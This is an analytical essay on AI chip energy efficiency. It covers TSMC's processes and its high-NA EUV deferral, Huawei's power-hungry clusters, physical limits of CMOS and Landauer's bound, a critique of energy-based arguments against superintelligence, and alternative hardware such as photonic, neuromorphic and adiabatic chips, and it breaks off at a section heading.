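TSMC's customers are asking for more energy-efficient chips, which these calculations favour. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at the company, told reporters on May 28, 2026 that AI's demand for electricity was making energy efficiency, rather than computing power, the main constraint on chip development. "The area customers most want improvement in is energy efficiency," he said, according to Sterling's report for Reuters. He added that this was true of phones as well as data centres.

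Zhang has an interest in this message, since lower power is one of TSMC's main selling points for each new process. The message and Wei's statement in January that silicon, not power, was the bottleneck can both be right, because a customer who can't get enough chips still wants each one to do as much as possible with the power at its site. TSMC had made efficiency a public goal even earlier. Reuters' *TSMC, chip design software firms tap AI* (2025) describes a range of methods that the company hoped would make AI chips about ten times more efficient, a far larger gain than any one process in the table offers.

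### Why TSMC delayed the next lithography machines

Five weeks before Zhang's remarks about energy, TSMC said it would not use ASML's newest lithography machines for production through 2029. Zhang gave cost as the reason, rather than a shortage of power.

The machines, called high-NA EUV, use the same extreme ultraviolet light as current ones. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by this number:

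smallest feature ∝ wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 reduces the smallest feature that one exposure can print from 13 to 8 nanometres. Manufacturers can also print finer patterns on the older machines by exposing and etching the same layer more than once, but this takes longer and creates more opportunities for error.

Bloomberg's King and Wu report in *TSMC says ASML's latest chipmaking gear is too pricey to use* that each high-NA machine costs more than €350 million, about $410 million, compared with a little over $200 million for an entry-level EUV machine. Zhang called the new machines "very, very expensive" and said TSMC could still get more out of the machines it already had. TSMC gave similar reasons a year earlier, when Zhang said in *TSMC skips high-NA for A14* (van Gerven, 2025) that A14 doesn't need high-NA and that limiting the number of masks,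 the patterned plates used for each exposure, is important for a "cost-efficient solution".

According to TrendForce, Wei said in June that TSMC had bought high-NA machines and would move them into production after improving efficiency and reducing costs. "Efficiency" there most likely means how productively the machines process wafers, not how much electricity the finished chips use.

By TSMC's figures, chips can still become more efficient despite the delay, since A14 achieves its 30% power saving on existing machines. If high-NA did reduce the power used by finished chips, the extra electricity used in the fab would hardly matter. Making the processor wafers for a gigawatt of data centre capacity takes roughly 0.4 TWh, about 1% of what that capacity could use in five years. A process that doubled the fab's electricity use would therefore save energy overall if it cut the chips' power use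 by a little more than 1%.

In September, TSMC set 2030 as the year it will start using high-NA EUV machines in volume production, and it expects the number of layers to grow as transistors become more complex (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*). The current masks are a problem for AI processors because a high-NA machine can print only half the usual area in one exposure, so a very large die needs two exposures that join exactly. TSMC and ASML plan to double the length of the masks from 6 to 12 inches, which would remove the join and make fabs more productive, as Evertiq's *ASML, TSMC to advance transition to large-format EUV photomasks* (2026) explains. According to Huang's *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers* (2026), the timetable is a pilot line by 2031 and full readiness for production by 2033.

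Although TSMC has deferred high-NA EUV, Intel and SK Hynix are preparing to use it as early as 2027 for AI processors and high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026). ASML plans to deliver at least 60 of the older EUV machines in 2026 and about 80 in 2027. Over the next few years, those deliveries matter more than high-NA to a buyer who wants more chips so that each can run more slowly.

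### China's trade of electricity for chip quality

Chinese companies face the opposite problem. China is building power stations quickly, but export controls deny it the best AI chips and the machines for making them. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says the new power stations could help China narrow its gap with the US.

Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 in one rack. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Huawei's system uses four times as much power as Nvidia's. *Huawei AI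 CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) finds that it uses 2.6 times as much energy for the same work. These figures imply that Huawei's system computes about one and a half times as fast. Part of the extra power goes to optical links, which use 14 converters per chip.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a larger example. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Epoch AI), Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from cooling equipment visible in satellite images that four of its buildings have 286 MW of IT power. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades indicated that three of the buildings were running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that those three held 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. That is equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the computing capacity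 of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the power of the operating buildings at 170 MW after allowing for empty racks, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs about 0.83 kW per H100-equivalent, so Horinger uses 2.5 times as much power for the same computing capacity. This agrees with the CloudMatrix comparison but isn't an independent measurement, because the analysts used the efficiency of Huawei's chips in their estimate.

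Horinger's extra electricity is affordable. If the site were as efficient as Colossus 2, it would need 103 MW less. Running at full power for a year, that difference amounts to 0.9 TWh, which costs about $50 million at $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025. The site cost $6.4 billion to build and equip, or about $1.3 billion a year over five years, so the extra electricity adds about 4%. The $56 price is also almost the same as Houston's, so China's advantage over the United States is more the availability of electricity for new sites than its price.

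Subsidies reduce the penalty further. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. If Horinger received the full discount, the saving would cover about four-fifths of the cost of its extra electricity. CSIS argues that once a country has its own chips, even poor ones, export controls can weaken in this way from "hard stops" into "cost taxes".

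Electricity can make up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, but not for a shortage of them. Epoch AI expects the company to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces the equivalent of 23 million. At Horinger's rate of power use per chip, Huawei's entire output would need less than 2 GW. Matching Nvidia would take 48 GW, which China could plausibly build, and about 39 million chips, which Huawei can't make. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

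Running the chips faster would help only a little. By the same approximation as before, raising voltage and frequency by 10% each gives 10% more work for 33% more power. A company with plenty of electricity and few chips should do this, but heat and wear soon prevent it from raising them much further.

Huawei's next chips may need even more power for the same work. Epoch AI projects that a sixth building at Horinger will open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DT chips, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies made by TSMC, from a stockpile that Huawei is using up, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC. The 950 has smaller dies, probably because large dies made on SMIC's process too often have defects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 950DT because its faster memory isn't included in H100-equivalents. Huawei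 plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip built that way isn't due until 2030.

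## How much more efficient can silicon chips become?

TSMC, with its new processes, and Huawei, with its stacked chips, are trying to get more FLOP per joule from the silicon transistor. Engineers have been making computers more efficient for eighty years, but physics limits how far they can go, and once the gains stop, power use will grow as fast as compute.

### Eighty years of gains

The long-run improvement in computers' energy efficiency is known as Koomey's law, after Jonathan Koomey, one of the researchers who warned against inflated forecasts of electricity demand. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) measured efficiency as the number of calculations a computer could do per unit of electricity at full load. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years between 1946, when the American military unveiled the ENIAC computer,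 and 2009. It rose even faster among the vacuum-tube computers that preceded the microchip, doubling every 1.35 years.

Progress later slowed because Dennard scaling ended. While it lasted, shrinking every dimension of a transistor by 30% cut both its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and its voltage by about 30%. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it fell to 0.7³, or 34%, of its previous value. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy by only 30%.

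The energy efficiency of computing doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, according to Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) gives a doubling time of 2.29 years for supercomputers from 2008 to 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning, and its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives about two years for the best chips.

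| Computers | Doubling time | Gain per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, 1946 to 2009 | 1.57 years | 56% | 83 times |
| All kinds, after 2000 | 2.6 years | 31% | 14 times |
| Supercomputers, 2008 to 2023 | 2.29 years | 35% | 21 times |
| Machine-learning GPUs | 3.0 years | 26% | 10 times |
| Leading AI chips | 2.1 years | 40% | 29 times |

### Where a chip loses energy

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present kind of chip can improve. Their model adds the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging the wires between them:

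energy per calculation = (energy per switch × switches) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

The table gives their ranges for a chip optimised for efficiency and working with 4-bit numbers. An attojoule is 10^-18 joules.

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip | Present chips |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03 to 1 attojoule | 100 attojoules or more |
| Switches per calculation | 30 to 3,000 | |
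| Wires charged per calculation | 30 to 3,000 | |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre | 20 to 200 picofarads | 200 picofarads |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a simple 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each calculation. Real chips also need control circuits. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit calculation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors are used for 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many per calculation as the bare multiplier needs.

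At the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), switching uses 52 attojoules per calculation and the wires use 55, which allows about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15, partly because either switching or the wires often used much more energy than these middle values.

Ho and colleagues compared their 4-bit limit with an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, which does 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided the limit by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. They give a range of 50 to 1,000 times, about one standard deviation either way, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside it.

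Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the formula after checking its size. If an H100's 80 billion transistors were the older, flat type, they would leak about 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. Based on one measurement, the same number of newer, fin-shaped transistors would leak about a hundredth of a watt. But leakage gets harder to ignore as the voltage falls. According to one study that Ho and colleagues cite, a practical transistor needs at least 0.5 volts. With the other quantities at their middle values, that voltage would lower the limit by a factor of 2.6.

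The wires are the most doubtful part of the estimate. Charging one wire takes about 24 attojoules today, compared with 0.18 at the middle of the estimate's ranges. Lower voltage accounts for a factor of 8 of that improvement, shorter wires a factor of 5 and lower capacitance a factor of 3. The industry's 2022 roadmap projects much less improvement by 2037. Its figures of 0.6 volts, wires of about 190 nanometres and unchanged capacitance would cut the energy per wire by a factor of only 1.7. If the roadmap is right, most of the efficiency gains before 2037 will have to come from circuits that do each calculation with fewer switches.

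### How much of the room is gone

Nvidia's Rubin chip, now in full production, shows the industry's progress since the H100. Nvidia gives its peak speed as 4 quadrillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 35 quadrillion at 4 bits. Its power rating is less certain, because Nvidia first announced 1.8 kW but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a newer figure of 2.3 kW from an unofficial source. The table uses 2.3 kW and adjusts the limit for precision by the same square rule.

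| Precision | H100, trillion FLOP per joule | Rubin | Central limit | Room left above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 | 1.7 | 290 | 170 times |
| 8 bits | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1,200 | 150 times |
| 4 bits | Not supported | 15 | 4,700 | 310 times |

At 16 bits, the precision that Ho and colleagues started from, Rubin is only 1.2 times as efficient as the H100, so nearly all of the 207-fold room for improvement remains. Meta's MTIA chip, which Epoch AI listed in 2024 at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule, was already more efficient than Rubin at this precision.

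At 8 bits, Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), which summarises data from SemiAnalysis, gives the same total, with a 47% gain from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. The gain is larger at 8 bits than at 16 because Nvidia chose to improve low-precision arithmetic more. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4 and 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16. The savings from using fewer bits are limited, because designers can't keep halving the number.

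Useful work per joule has grown much faster than FLOP per joule. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that GB300 racks process up to 15 times as much per megawatt as H100-generation systems when running agents on one large model. Nvidia credits closer links between more GPUs and software designed to suit them. These gains come from keeping the arithmetic units busy rather than from reducing the energy each operation uses, so the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated doesn't apply to them.

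### Landauer's limit

Thermodynamics sets a much more distant limit, which applies to any machine that erases information. A memory cell holding an unknown bit can be in two states, 0 or 1, and erasing the bit leaves only one. The cell's entropy, which measures the number of possible states, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat:

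minimum heat per bit erased = k × temperature × ln 2

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts this limit to FLOP per joule. It rounds the limit to 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit calculation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases eight bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and assumes 10 erasures per calculation, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. It assumes present chips achieve about 10^13, which would leave room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

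The starting figure was too high for March 2025. At 8 bits, an H100 performs 2.8 × 10^12 operations per joule, and Blackwell, which is 47% more efficient, performs 4.2 × 10^12. Rubin comes closer to the starting figure, at 7.6 × 10^12. The error matters little, since even starting from the H100 would add only half an order of magnitude to the possible improvement.

The assumption of 10 erasures matters far more. It is reasonable if it counts only the information lost between the start and end of a calculation. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Two 8-bit numbers and the old total go in and only the new total comes out, so the multiplication and addition together lose 16 bits, or 8 each. But an ordinary circuit reaches the result through many small steps and loses information at most of them. Only reversible computing, which keeps enough information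 to run each step backwards, could avoid those extra losses.

Ho and colleagues assume that a 4-bit calculation takes 30 to 3,000 switches, so by the square rule an 8-bit calculation takes 120 to 12,000. If each switch erases about one bit, the limit falls to between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. Switches also need more than the minimum energy, or random heat would flip them. For a reliable switch, Ho and colleagues use a range of about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit.

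| Limit at 8 bits | FLOP per joule | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten erasures per calculation, at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^19 | 4 million times |
| One erasure per switch, at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^18 | 4,000 to 400,000 times |
| CMOS, central estimate | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150 times |

Forethought's figure of six orders of magnitude is therefore an upper limit for a technology nobody has built. The estimate for CMOS is a better guide to what chipmakers can do with their existing factories, and Forethought also uses it for current technology.

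### How long the gains could last

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the time until it reaches the limit is:

years = ln(room for improvement) ÷ ln(1 + annual gain)

If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years (ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4, or 5.30 ÷ 0.336). Counting from the end of 2023, when Ho and colleagues published their estimate, chips would reach that level around 2039.

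| Annual gain | 50-fold | 200-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, about what TSMC's next process provides by itself | 35 years | 47 years | 61 years |
| 26%, machine-learning GPUs | 17 years | 23 years | 30 years |
| 40%, leading AI chips | 12 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 56%, the original Koomey's law | 9 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 100%, doubling every year | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |

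Uncertainty about the rate of improvement matters about as much as uncertainty about the limit. Rubin arrived about four years after the H100, so its 2.7-fold gain at 8 bits is equivalent to 28% a year. At that rate, the remaining 150-fold improvement would take another 20 years, compared with 15 at 40% a year. Progress will probably slow as chips approach the limit, because designers make the easier savings first.

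Even the full 200-fold gain in efficiency wouldn't hold down electricity use for long. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at its present rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would increase 200-fold in five and a half years, long before chips became that efficient.

But the limit still allows far larger training runs than any so far. Ho and colleagues calculated that chips at the central estimate of this limit, using as much energy as the world did in 2021, could do about 10^35 FLOP in a year. That is 200 million times the computation used to train Grok 4.

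### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that conventional chips use too much energy for an AI much more intelligent than people. Stiefel and Coggan called this a "hard limit" in their preprint. The published version says only that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer architectures. They estimate the power it would need as:

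power = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

Their main premise is that an AI must do as much computation as the brains it matches, however clever its program is. They measure the efficiency gap with the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kW for more than eight hours. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would need 2.7 GW, compared with the 12 watts they give for a real one. They put this ratio at 9 × 10^8, then multiply it by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than a brain, giving a gap of 2.7 × 10^13.

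They then assume that a superintelligence must outdo all eight billion people by a factor of three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. By their estimate, this would take 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Outdoing a single person by the same factor would take 970 terawatts (TW), about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Part of the gap comes from an arithmetic error, because 2.7 GW divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of Stiefel and Coggan's figure. More important, they accept that a program that reproduced what a brain does, without the biological detail, might be 1,000 times as efficient as the simulation. That would cut the power needed for a single brain from 970 TW to 0.97 TW, below the 1.2 TW of American capacity they use for comparison, although they say it wouldn't solve the problem. Correcting the division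 lowers the figure to 0.24 TW.

Simulating neurons can take far more computation than doing the same task directly, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than adding two numbers.

On tasks that today's agents can do, the efficiency gap between computers and the brain is far smaller than 2.7 × 10^13. A 12-watt brain uses 36 Wh in three hours. If the gap were that large, a computer would need 970 TWh for the same work, twice what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Yet OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the research tasks that are about three hours long. Our World in Data cites an IEA estimate of around 50 Wh for an agent request with reasoning, counting only the GPUs, and estimates for an average coding-agent task range from 13 to 330 Wh. OpenAI's tasks may well use more, but even at 10 kWh each, they would use less than 300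 times as much energy as the brain.

Stiefel and Coggan could reply that these models aren't superintelligent. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that language models don't attempt the "dynamical thinking" at which people excel. It also notes that a 20-watt brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer, but that comparison leaves out how much work each one does. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI chips had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Those chips serve around a billion people with a tiny fraction of the 970 TW that Stiefel and Coggan calculated for outdoing one person.

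Brains use far less energy to learn. A brain running at 12 watts uses 2.1 MWh in twenty years, while training a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days takes about 300 GWh, or 140,000 times as much. But a company can copy the trained model as often as it likes, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

Their formula gives very different answers with a more realistic efficiency gap. A gap of 100 allows 1,200 watts for the work of one brain, somewhat more than the 900 watts per AI researcher in Dean's forecast. The table keeps their threefold margin.

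| Efficiency gap | Brains to match | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^13 | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
| 2.7 × 10^13 | 1 | 970 TW |
| 100 | 8 billion | 29 TW |
| 100 | 1 million | 3.6 GW |

A few of the largest data centres could supply 3.6 GW, but matching everyone on Earth would take 24 times the generating capacity of the United States. Electricity therefore limits how much human-level work AI can do at once. If chips became 200 times as efficient, matching everyone would take about 140 GW, nearly five times the power capacity of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

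## Could energy limits push chipmakers to a different technology?

Conventional chips may keep improving for fifteen years or more, but a company short of power might not want to wait for those improvements. Engineers are working on several alternatives, most of which are designed to reduce the energy used to move numbers between memory and processor. Most still use CMOS for at least part of the chip.

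Researchers usually rate such chips in trillions of operations per second per watt, which is the same as trillions of operations per joule. With 8-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 does 2.8 trillion operations per joule and its Rubin does 7.6 trillion. Rubin does 15 trillion with 4-bit numbers. These figures cover a complete chip with its memory, so comparing them with a laboratory result for only part of a chip makes the laboratory result look too efficient.

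### Calculating inside the memory

An analogue in-memory chip does its calculations in the memory that stores a model's parameters, also called weights, so it doesn't have to fetch them. As *ROMER* (2026) explains, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows of a grid of cells. The current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a column add up in a shared wire, so the total current is the sum of products that the model needs. Converters then turn that current into a digital number.

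*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip from IBM and Micron that stores about 25 million weights in flash memory, the kind found in phones. The chip ran an image classifier with 11 million weights and correctly labelled 95.96% of a standard set of small photographs, compared with 96.39% for the same model in software. On a harder set with 100 categories, the gap was over three percentage points.

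The chip did up to 4.2 trillion operations per joule, with errors about as large as 3-bit weights would cause. That is more than an H100 does at 8 bits, but the closer comparison is Rubin, which does 15 trillion at 4 bits. The 4.2 trillion figure covers only the multiplications, because software outside the chip did the remaining steps. Narayanan and colleagues list analogue chips from 2022 to 2025 at 5 to 21 trillion operations per joule. They also list a digital chip from 2026 that calculates inside its memory and reaches 62.8 trillion at 8 bits. It holds only 131,000 weights, and its figure leaves out the energy used to reload them. Still, it is the most efficient chip in the comparison, and it uses ordinary CMOS.

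The IBM and Micron chip's biggest improvement is in capacity. At its density of about 5 million weights per square millimetre, a model with a trillion parameters would fill about three whole wafers. Capacity matters because the energy savings depend on keeping the weights in place. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) finds that analogue chips help most with prefill, which involves a lot of arithmetic. If the weights don't all fit, moving them during decoding uses up much of the saving. Batching and long agent conversations increase the amount of arithmetic relative to weight movement. But even a chip that held every weight would need ordinary memory for the cached conversation, which changes with every token.

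Existing factories can make these chips with some changes. The logic die came from a conventional 14-nanometre line with a few added layers, and the flash wafer was custom-made.

### Calculating with light

A light-based processor encodes its inputs in beams of light. The beams pass through a mesh of components that split and recombine them in proportions set by the weights, and detectors measure the result. Light loses little energy in the mesh, so each extra multiplication uses almost no additional energy.

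*Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) reviews the two most advanced photonic processors. One, by Ahmed and colleagues, ran an image classifier, a small version of the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electronic power, or 0.84 trillion operations per joule. An H100 chip does 1.4 trillion per joule even with 16-bit numbers. The other photonic processor, by Hua and colleagues, reached 2.38 trillion per joule, but on an optimisation problem rather than an AI model.

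Chips that compute with light save less energy than hoped, mostly because of the electronics around the light. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) finds that in one light-based design for recognising images, the converters from analogue signals to digital numbers use the most energy. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), moving data to and from memory often takes more energy than the calculation, and a fair estimate must also include the lasers.

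Size is also a problem, because optical components can't shrink much below the wavelength of light. Hua and colleagues' chip needs more than 16,000 components to hold a grid of 4,096 weights. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) also attributes several limits to the physics of optics, and suggests combining light-based processors with electronic ones that compute in memory.

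Manufacturing is less of an obstacle. Ahmed and colleagues stacked their optical chips with 12-nanometre CMOS control chips, and TSMC is starting to make optical components for network links. AI chips are therefore likely to use light to exchange data well before they use it for arithmetic.

### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips copy two features of the brain. They keep memory next to each group of artificial neurons, and a neuron uses energy mainly when a signal reaches it.

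In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip, Loihi 2. Their preliminary results show up to three times the speed and half the energy of conventional language models on an edge GPU, a small processor for devices such as robots. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a test on several Loihi 2 chips that used as little as a tenth of the energy of edge GPUs.

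Neither result shows that the chip would save energy in a data centre. An edge GPU typically serves one user, whereas a data centre can batch requests from many. In Luo and colleagues' server tests, batching requests cut energy per token by more than any saving measured on Loihi 2. Abreu and colleagues changed the model as well as the chip, replacing the usual matrix multiplications with simpler operations, so some of the saving may come from the model.

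Loihi 2 is a digital CMOS chip, so a fab could make more copies without new manufacturing technology. But AI companies would have to redesign their models to benefit.

### Superconducting circuits

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. Circuits made from them use switches called Josephson junctions, which represent a 1 as a brief voltage pulse. In *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, Kamal and Pedram (2026) put the energy of each switching event on the order of an attojoule. Today's silicon transistors need 100 attojoules or more.

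The circuits work at about 4 kelvin, or −269°C, so a refrigerator has to pump their heat up to room temperature. Thermodynamics sets the least power this can take:

refrigerator power ≥ heat removed × (room temperature − cold temperature) ÷ cold temperature

In a room at 300 kelvin, removing each watt of heat takes at least 74 watts of power. A refrigerator at a quarter of the ideal efficiency would need about 300 watts.

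Cooling uses enough energy to change which technology is more efficient. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) gives its design 93,184 billion neural operations per joule before cooling, and 311 billion after dividing by 300 to account for it. The best CMOS neuromorphic chip in the same table reaches 474 billion with its own cooling included. The superconducting design would be more efficient only if its refrigerator used less than 197 watts for each watt of heat it removed. The paper calls 300 an intentional exaggeration, but it is close to what a reasonably good refrigerator would use. A lower-power version of the circuits would reach 8,962 billion with the same allowance for cooling, which would be a large advantage if someone built it at scale.

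The circuits need energy for signal conversion as well as refrigeration. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) points out that the circuits' signals are in millivolts, while ordinary chips use volts, and that converting between them takes complex electronics that use a lot of energy.

Memory is an even bigger problem. Kamal and Pedram estimate that storing one bit takes 12 to 16 junctions. At 12 junctions per bit, a small language model with 8 billion 4-bit weights would need about 380 billion junctions. An existing superconducting neuromorphic chip that they cite has about 100,000 junctions.

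There are no measured results for a generative AI model running on superconducting circuits. Kamal and Pedram, who know of no earlier attempt to design one, simulated their design but did not build it. The design generates small, simple images and needs up to 6.2 million junctions, even with its weights wired in permanently. They based it on a process from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre, so producing it in volume would require new manufacturing lines.

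### Chips that use noise

Many AI models, including image generators, use random numbers. A conventional chip uses energy to suppress the random fluctuations in its circuits, then more energy to calculate artificial random numbers. Thermodynamic chips are meant to use the fluctuations directly as a source of randomness.

The start-up Normal Computing has gone furthest in running AI models this way. Coles, who works there, reports in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (2026) that its CN101 chip can generate handwritten digits, and that six of the chips together can generate small colour pictures. Coles calls the results small-scale and gives no energy figure. CN101 uses pseudo-random numbers instead of thermal noise. According to Kamal and Pedram, it is a digital CMOS chip in which every artificial neuron has its own circuit for producing these numbers. It therefore tests whether the method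 of calculation works, but not whether thermal noise saves energy.

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates that the company's Z1 chip, whose transistors run at very low voltage, would use less than a hundredth of the energy of an H100. The estimate assumes a specially designed language model in which each output depends on only four inputs, and a separate programmable chip to do the operations that Z1 can't. Extropic's founder, Guillaume Verdon, mentions energy savings of up to 10,000 times in specific cases in *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* (Communications of the ACM). Neither figure was measured on a working system running a large model.

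Measured savings are much smaller. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a machine with a million p-bits, built from programmable chips. P-bits are units that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds. The machine used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU, though on an optimisation problem rather than an AI model. Better GPU software might close much of that gap. The GPU took 20 picoseconds per flip, while specialised programs for a simpler version of the problem have reportedly taken 3 to 5 on an older GPU. But programmable chips are much less efficient than dedicated ones, so a purpose-built p-bit chip should do better.

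### Returning energy to the supply

A conventional circuit connects a capacitor abruptly to the power supply to store a 1 and drains it to ground to store a 0. It loses half of CV² as heat each time, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and later returns most of the charge to the supply. The loss from charging is then:

energy lost = ½CV² × (2RC ÷ T)

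R is the resistance of the switch, C is the capacitance being charged, and T is the time the voltage takes to rise. If T is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy as a conventional one. Doubling T halves the loss.

The circuit must also be able to undo its calculation to recover the charge fully. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that the charge needs a conducting path back to the supply, and that erasing an intermediate result removes that path. Keeping those results takes more transistors, but Forethought notes that reversible circuits could in principle lose less energy than Landauer's limit.

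Adiabatic circuits save far less energy in practical designs than in theory. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated them in one of TSMC's processes and found savings of up to about five times at reduced speeds. Some charge stays behind because the transistors stop conducting before the voltage reaches zero. Running the circuits very slowly doesn't help either, because leakage has longer to add up.

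Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) report the best measurement on an AI task in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*. Their chip classifies 64-pixel black-and-white images of arrows as pointing up, down, left or right. It used 2.1 times less energy than a simulated CMOS equivalent over 30 operations, and 6.8 times less over 500. In the longer test, the researchers let the supply voltage sag, which would save energy in a conventional circuit too. Both figures exclude the circuit that generates the rising and falling voltage. In the researchers' simulations, including it cuts the saving from about 2.7 times to 1.8.

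Fabs can already make adiabatic chips, and the one by Raghav and colleagues used an old 130-nanometre process. But it ran at 1 megahertz, over a thousand times slower than a GPU. An adiabatic circuit that runs ten times more slowly loses a tenth as much energy per operation, but it takes ten times as many circuits to produce the same output, which is a poor use of wafers while they are scarce.

### Fixing a model in the circuit

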